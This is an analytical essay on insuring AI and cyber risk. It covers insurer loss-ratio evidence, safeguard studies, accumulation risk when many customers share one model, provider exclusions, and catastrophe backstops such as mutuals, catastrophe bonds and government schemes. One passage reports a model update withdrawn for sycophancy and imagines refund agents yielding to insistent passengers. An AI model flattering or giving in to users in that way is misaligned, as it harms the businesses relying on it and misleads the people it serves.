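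### Are some insurers better at this?

Trout and colleagues sorted the 20 largest American cyber insurers by loss ratio for each year from 2018 to 2024. The best quarter of insurers had an average loss ratio of 29%. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They take this as a sign that disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims, in addition to charging enough.

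Sorting insurers by their results will always produce a gap between the best and the worst, even if they are equally skilled. Suppose 20 insurers each have an expected loss ratio of 50%, and luck makes their actual ratios vary with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The five luckiest will average about 23% and the five unluckiest about 77%, roughly the same gap as in 2019.

The wider gap in 2020 doesn't prove much either. The market's loss ratio rose by about half that year. If every insurer's ratio had risen by half, a gap of 53 points would have grown to about 80, more than the 74 that Trout and colleagues found. A low loss ratio can also mean high prices. By Trout's rule of thumb, a ratio below 40% suggests an insurer is charging too much.

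If insurers' results reflect skill rather than luck, the same insurers should tend to do well year after year. Woods and Wolff's table has complete figures from 2018 to 2022 for 12 large insurers, which is enough for a rough check. The first two columns of results below show the simple average loss ratio of each year's three best and three worst insurers. The last two show the same average for the insurers that were best and worst in 2018.

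| Year | Best three that year | Worst three that year | Best three of 2018 | Worst three of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 59% | 10% | 59% |
| 2019 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 45% |
| 2020 | 32% | 107% | 40% | 79% |
| 2021 | 28% | 108% | 53% | 57% |
| 2022 | 21% | 82% | 40% | 71% |

From 2019 to 2022, the gap averages 64 points when the insurers are regrouped each year and 23 points when they stay in their 2018 groups, so on these figures about a third of the gap persists.

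Beazley and Hartford Fire (a separate company from the boiler insurer) were each among the best three of the 12 insurers in four of the five years. If the rankings were random, a given insurer would do that well only 1.6% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain both results. Other insurers were much less consistent. Axis was among the best three for three years in a row, then had a loss ratio of 105% in 2021. Liberty Mutual was the worst in 2018, the best in 2020 and the worst again in 2022.

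Trout and colleagues single out Beazley for combining insurance with help in preventing losses, and its consistently low loss ratios fit their argument. But an insurer can also have low loss ratios because it charges more or because its customers are less attractive to criminals. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to compare the number and cost of claims among similar customers of different insurers.

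### Insured companies in Germany

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years among insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. They take this as further evidence that insurers reduce losses.

The insured companies may have differed from uninsured ones to begin with, or the group may have changed over the four years. When insurers tighten their requirements, they turn away companies with weak security, whose later losses count towards the total for the economy but not for the insured. Insured losses would then grow more slowly than losses across the economy, even if no company had improved its security.

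Policy limits could have a similar effect if the 70% refers to what insurers paid. Suppose a typical attack cost €1 million at the start and €3.5 million four years later, an increase of 250%. Under a policy with a €1.7 million limit, the insurer's payment would rise by only 70%. A better test would follow the same companies before and after they bought insurance, alongside similar companies that never bought it.

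### Which safeguards go with fewer claims?

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared real organisations' security with the attacks or claims they later suffered. Eleven came from industry, including studies by the brokers Marsh and Gallagher Re. Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer that produced one of the studies.

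| Safeguard or weakness | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening, such as switching off features nobody needs | Marsh | Companies that did it were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim |
| Software that its maker no longer supports | Coalition | Companies that used it were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim |
| A critical flaw left unfixed | Coalition | Companies with one were 33% more likely to make a claim |
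| Multi-factor authentication on an account | Microsoft | Intruders were 99% less likely to get in |
| Multi-factor authentication across a company | Marsh | The smallest effect of 11 safeguards |

The first result may overstate the effect of hardening, since companies that harden their systems probably do many other things well too. Marsh also relied on companies' own answers and tested the safeguards one at a time, so it couldn't separate their effects. If hardening alone explained the result, it would justify cutting the part of the premium that pays for claims by 82%, far more than the discounts insurers offer.

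Another study in the review shows how misleading this can be. Among ransomware victims, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. The difference is probably because companies that use it are better run and also keep better backups, since requiring a second proof of identity doesn't help restore locked files.

The evidence on how quickly companies install security updates is more convincing. Speed was among the strongest predictors in three industry studies, which used scans by different security firms and didn't depend on what companies said about themselves. But scans cover only systems that face the internet, and the industry reports often leave out how many companies they studied.

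Microsoft's and Marsh's results for multi-factor authentication can both be right. If a company protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts, an attacker can still look for one of the other ten. The company would probably answer "yes" on a questionnaire, much as ICS did before Travelers sued it. Woods and Seymour conclude that how well a company implements a safeguard matters more than whether it has one, so merely requiring the safeguard may not reduce claims much.

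Insurers have a better reason to use revenue than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest. Gallagher Re found that revenue predicted claims better than anything else it tested. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security measures to the model explained only another 3%. Larger companies have more for criminals to attack. Inspections are still useful for distinguishing between companies of the same size, which insurers can't do using revenue.

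### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Cyber losses nearly always involve an attacker who looks for weaknesses and changes tactics when a defence works, whereas many AI losses are accidents. A passenger with an unusual ticket isn't trying to fool the refund agent, so if the agent and its work stay the same, its error rate in May is a reasonable guide to its error rate in June. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge this difference but expect rapid changes in AI to cancel most of the benefit. An insurer can deal with some of these changes by requiring a new test whenever the model is replaced, but it gets no notice when criminals change their methods. Prompt injection involves an attacker, so it is much closer to ordinary cyber risk.

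AI systems are also easier to test than a company's cyber defenses. An insurer can test an AI agent on realistic tasks, which Trout considers cheap. An outside scan of a company can reveal an old server but not whether staff will fall for a fraudulent email.

But cyber insurers could test their customers too, and some early ones did. The practice faded as insurers sold to smaller companies and competed for business. Cheaper tests would make AI insurers less likely to stop testing, but a rival could still win customers by skipping the tests. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to prevent this by demanding the same minimum checks from every insurer they cover. Reinsurers probably have the power to do this in cyber insurance, where they receive about half of the premiums.

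Insurers may also find it easier to share data about AI failures than about cyberattacks. A detailed report on a company's network could help the next attacker, but data on how often an AI agent misreads fare rules usually couldn't.

AI losses are harder to price because they are spread across several kinds of policy. Separate cyber policies now cover most cyber risk, so specialist underwriters see the claims. Claims caused by the refund agent could instead fall under several policies. If a group of similar agents led to 60 claims a year, spread evenly over four kinds of policy, each team of underwriters would see 15. Each team's estimate of claim frequency would have about twice the relative uncertainty of an estimate based on all 60.

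This also weakens Trout's argument about activity. Most cover for AI agents is still silent, and insurers commonly base general liability premiums on sales or payroll. An airline that replaced its refund clerks with an AI agent could pay less under a policy priced on payroll, even though the agent added a new risk.

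## Which AI losses stay hard to price however good the inspection?

An underwriter could inspect the airline's refund agent perfectly and still not know whether next year's court rulings will make its mistakes more expensive, or whether a fault in the underlying model will affect hundreds of other customers on the same day. Insurers decide whether they can cover a risk using a standard checklist of nine criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982.

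| Criterion | What the insurer wants | Would inspecting the agent help? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Partly; tests can expose some systematic errors |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | For one customer, through payment caps, but not for a fault that many customers share |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Partly; settings limit what the agent pays, but not what a court awards |
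| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Partly; tests produce failures, but not claims |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers the losses and customers can afford it | Partly; the loading for uncertainty falls, but inspection costs money |
| Acceptable limits | Cover is large enough to be useful | A little |
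| Public policy | Cover doesn't conflict with society's values | No |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and makes liability clear | No |

The Geneva Association (2025) assessed generative AI against all nine criteria, and calls its ratings subjective. It found the most serious problems among the first five, which it classes as actuarial. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) summarize the work in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* and name the three criteria that stand out: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

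CSIS describes the same assessment inconsistently. In one place it counts three failures and five criteria under strain, and in another it counts three failures and six criteria at risk. It also lists loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss, although the Geneva Association expects AI losses to become frequent enough to meet that criterion in the medium term.

Of the three worst problems, inspection can largely fix only information asymmetry, but that doesn't make AI uninsurable. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) applied Berliner's insurability criteria to 994 cyber losses and found that the losses were highly interrelated, data were scarce and information asymmetries were severe. Insurers have kept selling cyber cover despite these problems.

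### A thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year that a fault in one widely used model leads to claims on 40% of the policies. The average rises by only about 2, to 12 claims a year, but a year with the fault brings about 400.

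If each claim costs $50,000, the expected loss is $600 a policy. At the 75% loss ratio from the house example, the insurer would charge $800 and collect $800,000 a year. The bad year would cost $20 million, or 25 years of premiums.

The insurer needs about $20 million in capital to be sure it can pay claims. If investors want an extra 10% a year for risking that money, the capital costs $2,000 a policy, more than three times the expected loss. A large insurer could use the same capital to back other risks and charge less. But if an inspection showed that the airline's own chance of a claim was half the usual 1%, the airline would save only $250 of the $2,600 it now pays to cover expected losses and capital.

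The insurer's claims record would be little help in estimating the shared risk. The insurer has a 95% chance of going ten years without a bad year, and in ordinary years it would pay out only about 63% of its $800 premiums. A rival that ignored the shared fault could charge far less and still look prudent for a decade. By the rule of three, the insurer would need about 600 years without such a fault to conclude that its annual chance was below 0.5%.

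Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim falls towards a floor:

variance → q(1 − q)(s − m)²

Here q is the chance of a shared fault in a given year, s is the average claim per policy in a year when it happens, and m is the average in an ordinary year. In this example q is 0.005 and, counting claims instead of dollars, s is about 0.4 and m is 0.01. The floor is then a standard deviation of about 28 claims per 1,000 policies. Ordinary luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 3 per 1,000 for an insurer with 1,000 policies and 0.3 for one with 100,000, but the floor is 28 for both.

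Spreading customers across different models helps. If two unrelated models each served half of the affected customers, and each had a 0.5% chance of a fault, bad years would come twice as often but bring 200 claims instead of 400. To do this, the insurer would need to know which model each customer used, and there would have to be enough unrelated models to choose from.

### What the customers have in common

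AI agents currently depend on a few suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the enterprise market for access to the models that agents run on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together provide roughly 60% of the underlying cloud services.

A provider can change the behaviour of many customers' agents at once without any attack or outage. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Refund agents on a model like that might all start giving in to passengers who insisted they were owed money.

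Trout and colleagues note that each provider runs several models with different weaknesses, and that most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well when a model stops responding, but is much less useful when the model keeps responding and approves slightly too many refunds, because nobody knows to switch.

Some shared causes lie outside the models. One appeal court ruling could make every company that uses an agent liable for a kind of mistake that used to cost nothing. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Agents belonging to different companies could also trigger harmful reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. An inspector who tested each agent separately would miss this. Trout and colleagues guess that at most fifty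 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

They also think accumulation risk from AI is low or manageable for now, because most agents do narrow jobs. When they wrote in July 2026, no shared fault of these kinds had caused a catastrophic loss. But the example above would also show no catastrophic loss in its first ten years.

### Excluding the provider's mistakes

Insurers currently control accumulation risk with low limits and with exclusions for failures at the model provider. A limit caps the payout on each policy but not the number of policies that pay, so 400 claims on policies with a $1 million limit could still cost $400 million.

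Contracts can also bundle related losses so that one limit applies to all, but the parties then have to agree on what makes losses related. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. If the refund agent misreads the same fare rule 3,000 times, the airline and its insurer could argue over whether that is one loss or 3,000.

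A policy exclusion for the provider's mistakes is hard to apply. Suppose the agent refunds passengers whose flights left on time. The model may have invented the cancellations, the booking system may have sent it blank departure times, or the developer may have told it to put keeping passengers happy above almost everything else. Only the invented cancellations would clearly be the provider's fault.

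Trout and colleagues suggest that a claims adjuster could find out by rerunning the same requests on the bare model, without the developer's software around it. The adjuster might also check any data the developer used to retrain the model, the documents the agent looked up, and whether its instructions pushed it towards the mistake. Trout and colleagues call the exclusion effectively unenforceable without logs that allow these checks.

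Good logs may not establish what caused a loss. The provider could have retired the model by the time the adjuster investigates, and a model that is still available may answer differently when asked again. An exclusion for errors that come from the model could also remove most of what the customer wanted to insure, because nearly every invented answer comes from the model in some sense. The customer may then have no one to recover the loss from, since CSIS reports that providers cap their liability in their contracts.

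### How the AI companies are insured

The model providers have trouble insuring themselves too. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage, according to CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Coverage the size of OpenAI's would have paid at most a fifth of that. Anthropic was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements.

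In a more recent Hindustan Times report, insurers that specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo says these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers have an interest in making the need look large, and the figures are for potential liabilities, not expected losses. The claim of a shortage is more credible, because a firm that sells AI insurance gains little by admitting that it can't supply its biggest customers.

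Other industries can buy much more cover. Trout finds single policies in the low billions of dollars for airlines and nuclear operators, and estimates that no company's combined cover exceeds $20 billion. Better evidence about AI might therefore raise today's limits substantially, but it would not get commercial insurers to cover a disaster costing hundreds of billions.

### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

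American nuclear power offers one model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of liability for an accident, reactor owners collectively cover about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues propose similar layers of coverage for AI, with a mutual insurer and catastrophe bonds among those in the middle.

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. In an AI mutual, the companies that train the most capable models would insure one another, so each would have a reason to watch the others and to fund safety research that benefits them all. Trout and colleagues cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that helps the nuclear industry police itself. But that mutual mainly insures its members' own plants and income, while an AI mutual would have to pay for harm to the public.

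An AI mutual would also have very few members. If five companies had to raise $13 billion between them, each would owe $2.6 billion, while the nuclear industry can divide the same sum among more than 90 reactors. A disaster at one AI company could damage the others' business just as their payments fell due. The members are fierce rivals and might not let one another's engineers inspect their unreleased models. Trout doubts that they would form a suitable mutual voluntarily and favours a law requiring catastrophe insurance, which would push them to form one.

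Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors, who put up the full amount in advance, earn a high rate of interest, and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Suppose an insurer issues a $100 million bond with a 0.5% yearly chance of total loss. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, but if investors want 5% a year above the safe interest rate, the cover costs $5 million a year, ten times the expected loss.

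Some researchers hope that trading in catastrophe bonds would reveal how likely investors think an AI disaster is. Trout and colleagues reply that investors know much less than the AI companies do, so somebody would still have to pay for a thorough assessment. Even in the cyber insurance market, these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover. Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with share prices, but AI bonds would lack that advantage. Companies connected with AI have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared, so an AI disaster could hit investors' bonds and shares together.

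The government is the remaining option for covering such losses. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism or charged much more to cover it, which held up construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. Congress then created a programme that shares insurers' terrorism losses. It brought insurers back, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it led to moral hazard. They prefer the Price-Anderson approach, which has earned the government a modest profit and leaves the industry with a large share of the loss.

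CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a backstop for AI and introduce it in stages. The main argument for acting early is that the government would probably have to help after a catastrophe anyway. By promising help beforehand, it could demand premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. It could also share summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private insurer could run.

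In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions why the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good. A national scheme might also do little for people harmed in other countries. The government would have to set its premium without past claims to learn from. If it assumed one disaster every 1,000 years when the true rate was one every 100, it would collect a tenth of the expected cost, and AI companies would have less reason to be careful.

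### Harm that never becomes a claim

A liability insurer prices what it expects to pay, which can be far less than the expected harm. Suppose an AI company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the company has a $1 billion policy and courts would hold it liable half the time, the insurer's expected payment is only $500,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but reduce the insurer's expected payment by only $250,000.

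Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. A company with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so if it might cause $100 billion in damage, it has little reason to buy cover for the other $90 billion. Requiring more insurance would help, up to the limit of what insurers can supply. But Trout notes that ordinary policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are some of the ways an AI catastrophe might happen.

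Harm can also go unpriced because nobody proves who caused it. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American firm's open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, a patient may have a fairly clear case against the local company, but the American firm's responsibility is unsettled. Many patients wouldn't know that the advice had harmed them. Even if inspectors measured the chatbot's error rate precisely, the American firm's insurer would still have little liability to charge for.

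Governments could change this by rewriting the rules on who has to pay. Strict liability would make a company pay for certain harms even if no one proved it was careless, although victims would still have to show what caused the harm. Trout and colleagues cite a proposal by law professor Gabriel Weil to award extra damages after a near-catastrophe, so that companies pay in advance for disasters that would bankrupt them. Other scholars want to limit such damages because they make liability harder to insure.

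A compensation fund could pay victims without deciding who was at fault, as funds in some countries do for vaccine injuries. If AI companies paid into it according to how much people used their models, they would bear some of the cost of harm that no court would attribute to them. But a careful company would pay the same rate as a careless one unless somebody inspected both.
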